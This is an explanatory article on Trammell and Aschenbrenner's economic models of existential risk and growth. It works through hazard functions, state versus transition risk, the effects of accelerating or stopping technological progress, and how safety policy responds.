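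The simulation in the 2024 version of the paper starts in about 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats year 75 as today. Technology grows 2% a year. As in the 2019 simulation, γ is 1.5, ρ is 2%, today's hazard is about 0.1%, and a year of life is worth four years of consumption today. The hazard rises 2% a year until about year 100, when it reaches roughly 0.17%. The planner then starts to restrict consumption, and the hazard falls, in the long run by 0.4% a year. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year. The chance of survival from today onwards is about 65% (X = 0.43).

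The two simulations give chances of survival of 19.3% and 65%, even though they start from the same hazard, impatience and curvature. In the 2019 simulation the hump lasts for centuries, whereas in the later one the hazard peaks about 25 years from now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their elasticities partly to make the curve easy to see on a graph. The gap between the two figures shows how much the chance of survival depends on the form of the hazard function, and neither figure is a forecast.

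Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider it unappealing that the planner in their simulation does nothing about safety while the hazard rises, and that the hazard falls as soon as the planner does something. In reality, efforts to prevent catastrophe have grown from almost nothing while the danger also seems to have grown. The 2019 model can produce this pattern because its first few safety workers are extremely effective, so it is always worth having some. They show that a similar change to their own formula, near x = 1, lets safety spending and the hazard rise together without affecting the long run.

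An appendix also covers a much broader family of hazard functions, again with γ above 1. If consumption grows without limit under the planner's policy, the hazard must approach zero. Otherwise, giving up consumption would still bring valuable gains in safety while extra consumption became almost worthless, so the planner would give up more. Survival also requires consumption to grow quickly enough. With a γ of 1.5, it must eventually outpace t². For some hazard functions, the best policy is to let consumption stop growing, and the hazard then usually stays above zero.

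*Summary*, an outline of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, describes his objections to the 2019 version of the argument. Thorstad considers that version the best case for thinking that today's danger is temporary. But he argues that technological growth, rather than consumption growth, probably drives the most worrying risks, and that it is unclear whether more safety labour would be enough to contain them.

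Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model is robust to his criticism. It partly answers the first objection, because T raises the hazard directly at any given x. It answers the second only by assumption, since both their formula and the broader family let the hazard fall to zero if society gives up all its consumption for safety. If even a small constant hazard remained however much society spent, X would be infinite for any γ.

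In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell still present the Kuznets curve as one of two indirect ways technology can lower risk, by raising "a planner's willingness to pay for safety". The other is that progress brings technological solutions sooner.

### How policy offsets a safety advance

Better safety technology lowers the hazard, which gives the planner less reason to employ safety workers. The following estimate of this response uses only the planner's condition and the hazard formula from Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, but the estimate is not his.

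Suppose the safety sector is small and ṽ does not change. Then 1 − εδṽ is close to 1, and moving a few safety workers hardly affects the size of the consumption workforce. The planner's condition reduces to

L_H ∝ δ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If a safety advance lowers the hazard by 10%, the planner wants 10% fewer safety workers. With consumption output roughly constant, the hazard formula is

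δ ∝ (B^α · L_H)^(−β)

Replacing L_H with δ gives

δ ∝ B^(−αβ) · δ^(−β)

and collecting the δ terms on one side gives

δ ∝ B^(−αβ/(1+β))

Without the planner's response, the exponent would be −αβ. The response multiplies the percentage fall in the hazard by about 1/(1 + β), which is 0.77 when β is 0.3. For example, when an advance doubles output per safety worker, the hazard falls by 19% if nobody changes jobs, but by only 15% if the planner responds. The planner's response shrinks the safety workforce by 15%, from 5% of workers to about 4.3%, so safety output rises by 70% instead of doubling.

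The approximation is fairly good for a safety sector of this size. Including the terms it omits lowers the factor for a small advance from 0.77 to 0.75. In the other direction, a permanently lower hazard makes the future more valuable, which raises ṽ and weakens the offset. This effect is slight when ρ is 2% and the hazard is 0.1%, because impatience accounts for nearly all of the discounting, but it would matter more for a patient planner.

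The offset grows as society gets richer. When nearly everyone works on safety, the planner uses more of each advance to move people back into consumption. In that limit, the same equations give a factor of

(γ − 1)/(ε + γ − 1)

which is 0.56 with the simulation's values. This calculation lets ṽ rise as people consume more. If γ were only slightly above 1, the factor would be close to zero, and people would take almost the whole benefit as consumption.

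These factors reduce the value of a lasting safety advance in Aschenbrenner's simulation. If nobody changed jobs, the advance would lower the hazard by 10% at every future date and raise the chance of survival from 19.3% to 22.8%. With the planner's response, the chance would rise only to between 21% and 22%.

The later model implies a much larger offset. It has no separate safety technology, but one can represent a safety advance as a fall in δ̄. While x is 1, the planner has no safety measures to relax, so a 10% fall in δ̄ lowers the hazard by 10%, although the planner then waits longer before restricting consumption. Once restrictions are in place, and if v stays roughly constant, the percentage fall in the hazard is roughly the percentage fall in δ̄ multiplied by (γ − 1)/(b + γ − 1), which is 0.2 in the simulation. The same fall in δ̄ then lowers the hazard by only about 2%, and people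 consume about 4% more.

In both models, the people who relax their safety efforts are better off by their own standards. Someone who cares mainly about X would want to pair a safety advance with a commitment that keeps existing protections in place, such as a treaty or a fixed safety budget. With the later model's parameter values, that commitment would make the advance about five times as effective at reducing the hazard.

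## Does faster progress in everything raise or lower total risk?

Better safety technology lowers the hazard, even if society relaxes some of its other precautions in response. The effect of faster progress in everything is less obvious, because both dangers and protections arrive sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this neutral acceleration by holding the sequence of inventions fixed and asking what happens if society moves through it faster.

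For example, suppose a dangerous method of engineering pathogens is due in 2040 and a vaccine against those pathogens in 2050. If all progress ran at double speed from 2030, the method would arrive in 2035 and the vaccine in 2040. The danger would come five years earlier, but the unprotected period would last five years instead of ten. Speeding up only safety technology would bring the vaccine forward and leave the method's arrival at 2040.

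Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, a lasting neutral acceleration never raises total risk and usually lowers it. That assumption leaves out the danger of the development process itself, and modeling this danger requires a different hazard function.

### Less time at each level

Suppose technology has to pass through three stages that normally take fifty years each. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year in the first stage, 0.3% in the second and 0.05% in the third, after which it is low enough to ignore. Each stage adds its hazard rate times its length to the cumulative hazard X, for a total of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.225.

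| Stages that take 25 years instead of 50 | X | Chance that no catastrophe ever happens | Chance of surviving the first 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 79.9% | 95.1% |
| First only | 0.200 | 81.9% | 90.5% |
| Second only | 0.150 | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| All three | 0.113 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

Shortening only the first stage brings the most dangerous stage forward by 25 years, which doubles the cumulative risk of the first fifty years. Yet the chance of long-run survival rises, because society spends less time in the first stage and no more time in the most dangerous one. In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that people who see the hazard rise after an acceleration may be under an "illusion of risky growth".

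The general argument replaces the stages with a continuous level of technology, T. Cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(T(t)) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

Let s(T) be the speed of progress at level T, meaning the amount by which technology rises per year. A small step dT then takes dT/s(T) years. If technology rises continuously and without limit, it passes through every level exactly once, so one can add up the risk by level instead of by date:

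X = ∫ δ(T)/s(T) dT, from today's level to infinity

The hazard rate δ(T) is the danger per year at level T, and 1/s(T) is the number of years society spends on each unit of progress there. Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress over any range of levels reduces the risk from that range and leaves the risk from all other levels unchanged.

In this model, faster progress lowers cumulative risk whether the next technologies are dangerous or protective, because society gets through the dangerous ones sooner and gets the protective ones sooner. The reduction is larger when the hazard rate is higher. Doubling the speed of progress for one year lowers cumulative risk by 0.001 if the hazard rate is 0.1%, and by 0.003 if it is 0.3%. A society that can speed up only temporarily should therefore, in this model, do so when the hazard rate is highest.

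### When total risk is infinite

A temporary acceleration lowers X only if X was finite to begin with. It removes a finite amount of risk, so an infinite X stays infinite and catastrophe remains certain.

A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite X finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1%/T, and T starts at 1 and rises by 1 every century. The hazard falls to half its initial level after 100 years and a third after 200, which is too slow for survival. If technology instead followed

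T = (1 + t/100)²

the hazard would fall to a quarter after 100 years and a ninth after 200. X would then be 0.1, and the chance of survival 90.5%.

Progress has to get faster and faster relative to its old pace. Doubling the speed at every level would not have worked, since half of an infinite quantity is still infinite.

The same distinction explains why speeding up all technologies slightly raised the risk over a century in the 2019 formula with ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. X is infinite at both speeds, so catastrophe is unavoidable and faster growth brings it sooner. With the elasticities swapped, raising the growth of both outputs from 2% to 3% a year lowers X from 0.5 to 0.33 and raises the chance of long-run survival from 61% to 72%.

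For someone who cares only about whether civilisation lasts, neutral acceleration therefore seems safe, because it helps if survival is possible and otherwise changes nothing. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that the argument so far offers no reason to think survival is possible. If technology has raised the hazard throughout history, the case for acceleration would rest on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. Their main reason for optimism is that richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, which requires γ to be above 1.

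The bet is also worse for someone who cares how long civilisation lasts. With a γ of 0.5 and the other values of the later simulation, the hazard eventually settles at 0.5% a year, and civilisation then lasts another 200 years on average. A society that stopped at a hazard of 0.1% a year would last 1,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

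### Lasting gains and passing booms

The change from dates to levels applies to lasting progress. A temporary boom in technology or output leaves the later path where it was. Society still goes through the whole dangerous period, and if a larger economy is more dangerous, the boom adds risk while it lasts.

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 simulation, doubling population growth for thirty years raises the chance of survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. Population growth speeds up technology in that model because a larger population includes more scientists. The simulation assumes 1% growth, so doubling it for thirty years leaves the population permanently about 35% larger than it would have been. A boom that leaves no lasting gain instead lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points.

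The lasting acceleration lowers cumulative risk by about 0.075, which equals 75 years of risk at today's hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The passing boom raises it by about 0.009. Both effects are small compared with the total X of about 1.65, so even a generation of much faster growth leaves most of the risk in place.

In the later model, the effect of a temporary boom depends on whether the planner has started to restrict consumption. Before then, with a = 1 as in the simulation, a boom that raises technology by 10% raises the hazard by 10%. If the boom lasts ten years and the hazard would otherwise have been 0.1% a year, it adds 0.001 to X.

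After restrictions begin, the planner uses some of the extra wealth for safety. The same boom then multiplies the hazard by

1.1^(−(b−a)(γ−1)/(b+γ−1)) = 1.1^(−0.2) = 0.981

with b = 2 and γ = 1.5. The hazard is about 1.9% lower during the boom, so in this later period even a gain that society cannot keep makes it slightly safer.

### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate what would happen if technology jumped ten years ahead today and then kept growing at its usual rate. Today is year 75 of their simulation, when the hazard is 0.1% and rising by 2% a year. The jump raises the technology level by about 22%, since e^0.2 is about 1.22.

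Because the planner's choice depends on the level of technology and not on the date, society continues exactly as it would have done ten years later. The leap cuts ten years out of the hazard curve and moves everything after them forward. The risk it saves is

0.001 · ∫ e^(0.02t) dt, from t = 0 to 10

= 0.05 · (e^0.2 − 1) ≈ 0.011

A decade of general progress multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, raising it from about 65% to 65.7%. To get the same gain by lowering the hazard directly, a society would have to cut it by about 2.6% at every future date. A well-aimed safety programme might therefore match a decade of general progress with a fairly small reduction in the hazard, provided that policy did not offset that reduction.

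The benefit of the leap also takes a long time to appear. The hazard immediately rises from 0.1% to 0.122%, and it peaks in 15 years instead of 25. On the simulation's path, for a little over a century, the society that leapt ahead is less likely to have survived to date than the one that didn't. The gap is widest after about 23 years, at roughly half a percentage point. The gap then narrows because the society without the leap still faces hazard levels that the other has already passed.

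Most of the people who bear this extra risk therefore do not benefit from the reduction in X. Someone who cares much more about the next fifty years than about later centuries could reasonably oppose the leap on safety grounds, but might still want the extra consumption.

### Faster growth expected in the future

People have time to anticipate a gradual acceleration, unlike a sudden leap. In the later model, this gives them a second reason to become safer, because they have more to lose from a catastrophe if they expect to be richer. The planner therefore restricts consumption more strictly before the extra wealth arrives.

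Once restrictions are in place, the hazard at a given level of technology is proportional to v^(−b/(b+γ−1)), where v is the value of the whole future. The exponent is −0.8 in the simulation, so if expected growth raises v by 10%, the hazard immediately falls by about 7%. A slightly higher v does not change the hazard while the planner still allows full consumption, because the first sacrifice for safety is not yet worth making.

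The effect is also limited when γ is above 1, because v then has a ceiling and further growth eventually adds almost nothing to v. Most of the long-run case for acceleration comes from spending less time at each level.

This leads to a simple rule for how total risk depends on the growth rate. If technology always grows at rate g, its speed at level T is gT, and

X = (1/g) · ∫ δ(T)/T dT

If the hazard at each level stays the same, doubling the growth rate halves X. The chance of survival then rises to its square root. For example, a 65% chance would rise to about 81%, or to about 87% if the growth rate tripled. The gains are larger if people also respond to the prospect of faster growth.

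If the hazard comes only from having technology, faster growth always lowers total risk, so no finite growth rate minimises it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in their December 2025 abstract that, more generally, the risk-minimising rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so society faces no trade-off between the two.

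In a business commentary on the paper, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the same version that explains why the best growth rate can be finite. Faster growth may increase the danger from developing new technology while reducing the danger from existing technology, and the best rate then balances the two. The best rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

The formula without development risk is hard to believe when g is extremely large. X approaches zero as g grows, which implies that a society that went from today's technology to the most advanced possible in a single afternoon would face almost no risk. It would have no time to suffer from any dangerous technology, but it would also have no time to test one. The formula is more credible for moderate changes in speed.

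### Stopping and slowing down

Stagnation makes eventual catastrophe certain, even if the society stops before its most dangerous inventions, because the existing hazard never goes away. A planner who values consumption will not remove the remaining hazard, because that would mean giving up all consumption.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might then be much lower than today. But the survivors would mostly have to repeat the past century, with its nuclear standoffs, heavy emissions and dangerous biotechnology. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

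In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, a page about his magazine article on the 2019 paper, Aschenbrenner summarises his view as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". According to the paper's abstract, even short-term stagnation could substantially hurt humanity's long-run chances.

In the later simulation, short pauses appear to add less risk. If all progress stopped for ten years at today's hazard and then resumed, X would rise by 0.01 and the chance of survival would fall from 65% to 64.4%. A fifty-year stop would lower it to about 62%. The same fifty years near the peak, at a hazard of 0.17% a year, would do more harm, adding 0.085 to X. In this model, a pause is disastrous only if it lasts for centuries or never ends.

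Growth can slow down forever without making catastrophe certain, if it does not slow down too quickly. Suppose γ is above 1 and technology eventually grows in proportion to t^k. Its percentage growth rate is then k/t, which falls towards zero. In the long run, the planner lowers the hazard by

(b−a)(γ−1)/(b+γ−1) per cent

for each 1% of growth in technology. The hazard is therefore proportional to t raised to the power of minus k times this fraction, and X is finite only if that power is steeper than −1. This requires

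k > (b+γ−1)/((b−a)(γ−1))

With a = 1, b = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 2.5/0.5, or 5. The 2024 version of the paper has a − b where it should have b − a, both in this formula and in the exponent just before it. As printed, the formula gives a threshold of −5, so any growth would be enough. The growth rates elsewhere in the paper confirm that the correct value is 5.

A society could not easily tell from its growth rate which side of the threshold it was on. If k is 6, technology grows by 0.6% a year after a thousand years, and survival is possible. If k is 4, it grows by 0.4% a year at that point, and catastrophe is certain. In both cases growth keeps slowing and the hazard keeps falling.

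### When safety runs on its own calendar

All these results assume that everything that affects the hazard moves faster together, or that a planner adjusts policy as technology advances. The example in which speeding up only the risky technologies makes catastrophe certain breaks both assumptions, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner let safety improve on a fixed calendar in it. The hazard rate is

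δ = T · x

where T = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^(−2). Here x stands for policies and tools that make society safer over time, independently of the technology that somebody might accelerate. Slowly developing international institutions could work like this, if their progress depends mainly on years of negotiation and experience.

X equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and is infinite when k is 1 or more. If technology stands still (k = 0), X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%, compared with 14% at k = 0.5. Stagnation is safer than growth in this example because safety keeps improving after technology stops.

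The argument about time spent at each level fails because a faster society reaches each level with less protection. With k = 0.5, technology reaches level 4 after 15 years. With k = 1.5, it gets there after about a year and a half, when x has had little time to fall. Technology moves through that level 19 times as fast, but the hazard there is 40 times as high, so the risk from that level roughly doubles.

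The example becomes a neutral acceleration if safety speeds up too. Replacing (1 + t) with (1 + t)³ in both formulas raises k from 0.5 to 1.5 and changes x from (1 + t)^(−2) to (1 + t)^(−6). The table compares this with speeding up only one of the two.

| What speeds up | T | x | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 + t)^0.5 | (1 + t)^(−2) | 2 | 14% |
| Technology alone | (1 + t)^1.5 | (1 + t)^(−2) | infinite | 0 |
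| Technology and safety | (1 + t)^1.5 | (1 + t)^(−6) | 0.29 | 75% |
| Safety alone | (1 + t)^0.5 | (1 + t)^(−6) | 0.22 | 80% |

The example supports differential development. Speeding up everything is far better than leaving both speeds alone, but speeding up only safety is better still, and speeding up only the dangerous part leaves no chance of survival. The numbers depend on the functions chosen, but whenever x reduces the hazard independently of T, getting more x sooner lowers X without making any danger arrive earlier.

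A real acceleration is unlikely to speed up everything equally. A subsidy for computing, for instance, may advance weapons design and vaccine design by similar amounts while doing nothing for arms control. Whether it lowers total risk depends on how much of the protection against those weapons comes from technology, how much from policy that responds to technology, and how much needs calendar time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that protection from technology and responsive policy can make acceleration safer, but that protection needing calendar time can make acceleration raise risk instead.

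Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their argument does not count against regulating the use of risky technologies. Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. 2PM goes further and tells business leaders to express caution "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". But in the later model, a ban on a dangerous production process is a low x, and the optimal policy eventually includes more and more such restrictions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress.

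*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how delaying only the dangerous part of progress can lower risk. In one scenario, an AI lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the same speed as it would have without the delay. Its computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts capability research a year late, that research takes only an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The lab can use much of the rest for safety.

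The wait doesn't change how long the lab spends at each level of capability, including the dangerous ones, once development starts, and it adds some risk from the AI that already exists. Yet if the lab puts all the spare computing power into safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the scenario's full-speed case. The 8% assumes that safety research is only just productive enough for the lab to keep its promised limits on both monthly risk and delay. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the lab also stopped its safety research during the wait, the wait would only add to the risk.

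## What if the danger comes from developing a technology?

The argument that faster progress shortens the time spent at dangerous levels of technology applies to state risk, the danger from having a technology. State risk lasts as long as the technology does. Transition risk comes from developing a technology and ends when development ends. If most risk is transition risk, speeding up all progress can lower total risk, raise it or leave it unchanged.

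Nuclear weapons have posed both transition risk and state risk. Before the first test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This was a transition risk, because the danger would have been over moments after the test. The arsenals governments later built are a state risk, because they could cause a catastrophe in any year they exist. In their conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two other examples of transition risk: a virology laboratory working at the frontier of research, and the building of an AI with unknown but immediate effects.

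### The urn and Russian roulette

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, which humanity cannot put back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The urn describes transition risk only if a black ball does its damage at once. In one of Bostrom's examples, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make from common materials. The destruction then comes from people who use the discovery, perhaps years later, so the risk is a state risk.

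Jones's Russian roulette model attaches a probability to each draw. *When Technology Goes Bad*, an essay on the harms of innovation, presents the danger as a risk to everyone and not just to the researcher. In the notation of the later model, with Ṫ for the amount by which technology T rises per year, the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · Ṫ/T

Ṫ/T is the growth rate of technology. If δ̄ is 0.05, for example, 2% annual growth creates a hazard of 0.1% a year. Each doubling of technology then adds about 0.035 to cumulative risk X, whether it takes 35 years or 17. Slower growth lowers the yearly hazard, but the society faces it for longer before reaching the same level of technology. If growth never ends, X is infinite at any growth rate.

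Jones finds that a planner with γ above 1 eventually stops. The last gains in consumption are worth too little to justify another draw. Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive the stopping point in an appendix:

T = ((δ̄ + γ − 1)/δ̄)^(1/(γ−1))

A T of 1 is the consumption level at which life is barely worth living, and today's level is about 9 in the paper's simulation. With δ̄ = 0.05 and γ = 1.5, the planner stops at T = 121, when people are about 13.5 times as rich as today. At 2% growth, this takes 130 years and adds 0.13 to X, which gives an 88% chance of survival. The formula does not include impatience because the extra consumption and the loss from a catastrophe would both last forever, so discounting shrinks them equally.

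### When speed matters

In Jones's model, two experiments are exactly as dangerous together as one after the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this assumption with a more general hazard function:

δ = δ̄ · T^a · Ṫ^ζ · x^b

As before, x is the fraction of possible consumption that policy allows. The new exponent ζ (zeta) is the percentage by which the hazard rate rises when progress is 1% faster. When ζ = 0, the model is the same as their model of state risk. Jones's model has ζ = 1, a = −1 and no policy response, and his later model of AI risk is essentially the same.

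Without a policy response, x stays at 1. Adding up the risk by level of technology, as for state risk, gives

X = ∫ δ̄ · T^a · Ṫ^ζ dt = ∫ δ̄ · T^a · Ṫ^(ζ−1) dT

Doubling the speed of progress at some level multiplies the risk from that level by 2^(ζ−1). The risk falls by 29% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, and doubles if ζ is 2. Faster progress therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

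Nobody has measured ζ, and it probably differs between fields. It could be below 1 if much of the danger comes from keeping hazardous samples during a project, since finishing sooner means storing them for less time. It could be above 1 if safety inspectors are overstretched, or if researchers start the next experiment before they have learned from the last.

The value of ζ also affects whether a planner should ever stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that Jones's result depends on ζ being exactly 1. If ζ is below 1, very fast progress carries almost no risk per discovery, so a planner without safety policies would prefer a rapid advance to stopping. If ζ is above 1, the same is true of very slow progress, so advancing very slowly is better than stopping. But with ζ below 1, the formula is hard to trust at very high speeds, because it implies that a century of discoveries would be nearly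 harmless if they all happened at once.

### Stopping is different from slowing down

If ζ is above 0, the hazard rate is zero when progress stops. Stopping is therefore the safest path in this model, even when faster progress is safer than slower progress.

Suppose a hundred equally dangerous discoveries lie ahead, and society normally makes one a year at a hazard of 0.1% a year. The table uses a ζ of 0.5 and no policy response.

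| Speed | Time needed | Hazard per year | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the normal speed | 50 years | 0.141% | 0.071 | 93.2% |
| Normal | 100 years | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| A hundredth of the normal speed | 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1 | 36.8% |
| Stopped before the first discovery | Never | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The slowest society has a tenth of the normal hazard rate but faces it for a hundred times as long. Unlike the society that stops, which makes no discoveries, it eventually makes them all. It has a 99% chance of surviving the first century, which makes it much safer than the normal society over that period, and it takes a thousand years to accumulate as much risk as the normal society does in that century.

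The stop has to be permanent. A society that stopped for fifty years and then resumed at its old speed would face the same experiments with the same dangers, unless it had used the time to prepare. A permanent stop would be hard to arrange. In an article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, John von Neumann argued that invention is hardly separable from scientific inquiry, and that prohibiting it is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age".

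Stopping development also leaves any state risk in place. The commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* who expected the hazard to fall close to zero once invention stopped in effect assumed that nearly all risk is transition risk. If four fifths of a 0.1% hazard came from existing weapons and other existing technology, stopping would lower the hazard only to 0.08%.

### What changes when policy responds

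A planner who sees more dangerous experiments under way has a reason to spend more on safety. Once it is worth restricting consumption at all, the planner follows the rule from the state-risk model, C^(1−γ) = b · δ · v, where v is the value of the future. Putting C = T · x and the new hazard function into this rule gives, for a brief change of speed at a given level of technology,

x ∝ Ṫ^(−ζ/(b+γ−1))

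Faster progress therefore leads to stricter policy. With this x, the hazard rate is proportional to Ṫ^(ζ(γ−1)/(b+γ−1)). Dividing by Ṫ, because faster progress spends less time at each level, gives the risk from that level:

risk per unit of progress ∝ Ṫ^(ζ(γ−1)/(b+γ−1) − 1)

This falls with speed if the exponent is negative, which means

ζ < 1 + b/(γ − 1)

With the simulation's values of b = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. The table shows what happens if progress briefly doubles in speed.

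| ζ | Risk from each level, x fixed | Risk from each level, x responds | Consumption given up meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as high | 0.54 times as high | 13% |
| 1 | Unchanged | 0.57 times as high | 24% |
| 2 | Doubled | 0.66 times as high | 43% |
| 5 | 16 times as high | Unchanged | 75% |

In the third row, the hazard rate would quadruple if policy stayed the same. Because people give up 43% of their consumption, the rate rises by only 32%, and they spend half as long at that level. Few real societies would accept such a sacrifice to speed up research.

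A higher γ lowers the threshold, to 3 at γ = 2 and 2 at γ = 3. Although a high γ makes people willing to pay for safety as they get richer, it also makes each further cut in consumption hurt much more than the last, so the planner responds less to a sudden increase in danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that b is greater than a + ζ, which replaces b > a as the condition for survival when technology grows exponentially. If a is at least −1 and γ is at most 2, this assumption guarantees that ζ is below the threshold, so whenever survival is possible in the model, a brief acceleration lowers total risk once safety restrictions are in place. They consider values of γ up to 2 standard in macroeconomics.

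Before restrictions begin, though, the threshold is still 1, and in the simulation they have not begun yet. If ζ is 2 and a is −1, the simulated path stays the same, but if progress is briefly 10% faster today, the risk from the levels it passes through rises by 10%. The same acceleration after restrictions have begun lowers that risk by about 6%.

A longer acceleration also changes v. With state risk alone, it could only raise v and make the planner more careful. But when development itself is risky, speeding it up brings danger as well as wealth, so v could fall and the planner would relax safety policy.

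### One safeguard for many experiments

The threshold of 5 depends on a generous assumption about safety. Because x^b multiplies the whole hazard, a given cut in consumption reduces the risk from every experiment under way by the same percentage, however many there are. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, b is about 1 and society wants to halve the risk from two experiments. It has to halve consumption for two periods if the experiments happen one after the other, but for only one period if they happen together.

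This is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which tests sewage for pathogens so that health authorities can catch an outbreak early. The same system works whether pathogens could escape from one laboratory or twenty. But it is not reasonable for protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own.

Suppose researchers plan a hundred risky experiments. Monitoring costs $1 billion a year, and equipment costs $100 million per experiment.

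| | Ten experiments a year for ten years | Twenty a year for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of monitoring | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Total cost of equipment | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Going faster halves the cost of monitoring, so society could afford much better monitoring during those five years. It saves nothing on equipment.

A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how much this matters. Let n be the number of experiments per year and s the spending on protection for each one. Suppose the hazard is proportional to n^ζ · s^(−k), where k measures how well the protection works. If total spending, n · s, is small compared with consumption, the planner keeps it roughly proportional to the hazard. Solving for s gives

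risk per experiment = δ/n ∝ n^((ζ−1)/(1+k))

This rises with n whenever ζ is above 1. The planner's response reduces the effect of speed, but the threshold is again 1. With ζ = 2 and k = 1, doubling the speed raises the risk per experiment by 41%.

The assumption of shared safety also has strange implications when technology advances very quickly. With ζ = 1, the planner's best response to a thousandfold acceleration would be to cut consumption by 94%. A decade of discoveries would then take less than four days and carry only 0.4% of the original risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates this channel, and they do not present it as a thorough study of transition risk.

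Separate safeguards can still make a society very safe, although they don't lower the risk per experiment when many are run at once. Another appendix, on state risk, gives each unit of consumption its own safeguards, which fail independently, so each extra safeguard removes the same percentage of the remaining danger. With γ = 1.5 and 2% technology growth, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year, compared with 0.4% in the main simulation.

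### The best speed when both risks exist

When ζ is above 0, the hazard falls to zero if progress stops, so this hazard function cannot describe a world that also has nuclear arsenals, which remain dangerous without further progress. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* combines the danger from developing technology with the danger from existing technology, so the growth rate that minimises risk can be finite but stays above zero. In the passage that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, which corresponds to a ζ above 1.

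An example with no policy response shows how the two risks combine. Let s now be the speed of progress relative to today's. Suppose that, at today's speed, the next stretch of technology would add D to X through state risk and E through transition risk. At speed s, it adds

X = D/s + E · s^(ζ−1)

With ζ = 2, D = 0.08 and E = 0.02, X is 0.10 at today's speed. It falls to 0.08 at twice that speed, returns to 0.10 at four times, and is 0.17 at half. As progress approaches a standstill, X grows without limit, because society never gets past its existing dangers.

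If ζ is above 1, the speed with the lowest risk is

s = (D/((ζ − 1) · E))^(1/ζ)

The next table uses ζ = 2.

| Share of the risk at today's speed that is state risk | Speed with the lowest total risk |
|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 times today's |
| 80% | 2 times today's |
| 50% | Today's |
| 20% | Half of today's |
| 1% | A tenth of today's |

The best speed can therefore be positive but much slower than today's. People who agree that permanent stagnation is dangerous can still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down, depending on how much of the risk they attribute to existing technology. If ζ is 1 or less, this example has no finite best speed, because going faster always lowers state risk and never raises transition risk.

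### Which technology should come first

The order of inventions matters more for transition risk than for state risk, because a safeguard against transition risk has to be ready before the dangerous experiment, while one against state risk is still useful if it comes late.

Suppose an experiment adds 0.05 to X all at once, and a safeguard would halve that danger. The safeguard lowers X by 0.025 if it is ready before the experiment, but does nothing if it arrives a day late. If the same 0.05 instead came from a hazard of 0.1% a year for fifty years, a safeguard that arrived ten years late would still lower X by 0.02.

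Speeding up both technologies equally does not help if the experiment is due first, because the experiment still takes place without the safeguard. When ζ = 1, speeding up both leaves the transition risk unchanged. Bringing only the safeguard forward, or delaying only the experiment, can halve that risk.

Waiting for a safeguard prolongs any existing danger that the new technology would remove. In the example, suppose the experiment would lead to a technology that ends a state risk of 0.1% a year. Each year of waiting then adds 0.001 to X, so waiting lowers total risk if the safeguard takes less than 25 years. If the existing danger were 0.5% a year, the limit would be five years.

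## What evidence supports the hazard formula, and what speaks against it?

Whether a society can survive in these models depends on the exponents in the hazard formula, and nobody has measured them. Aschenbrenner gives one historical argument that ε is larger than β, and takes the other parameters from economic research on different questions. The historical argument is weaker than it looks, partly because the formula fails for a society with no safety output.

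### The argument from rising risk

World output has grown manyfold over the past century. Aschenbrenner argues that the danger to civilisation has grown manyfold too, because nuclear winter, catastrophic climate change and engineered pandemics all became possible in that time. He could not find good data on safety spending, but he concludes that safety's share of output has probably risen, because efforts such as nuclear disarmament, climate policy and AI safety research began only in the past century and seem to be intensifying.

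In the hazard formula, a rising safety share should lower C/H, which reduces the hazard. If the hazard rose anyway, the scale effect must have raised it, so ε must be larger than β.

The same reasoning gives the size of the gap, which Aschenbrenner does not calculate. Suppose β is 0.3 and output grew twentyfold while C/H stayed the same.

| Rise in the hazard | ε − β | ε |
|---|---|---|
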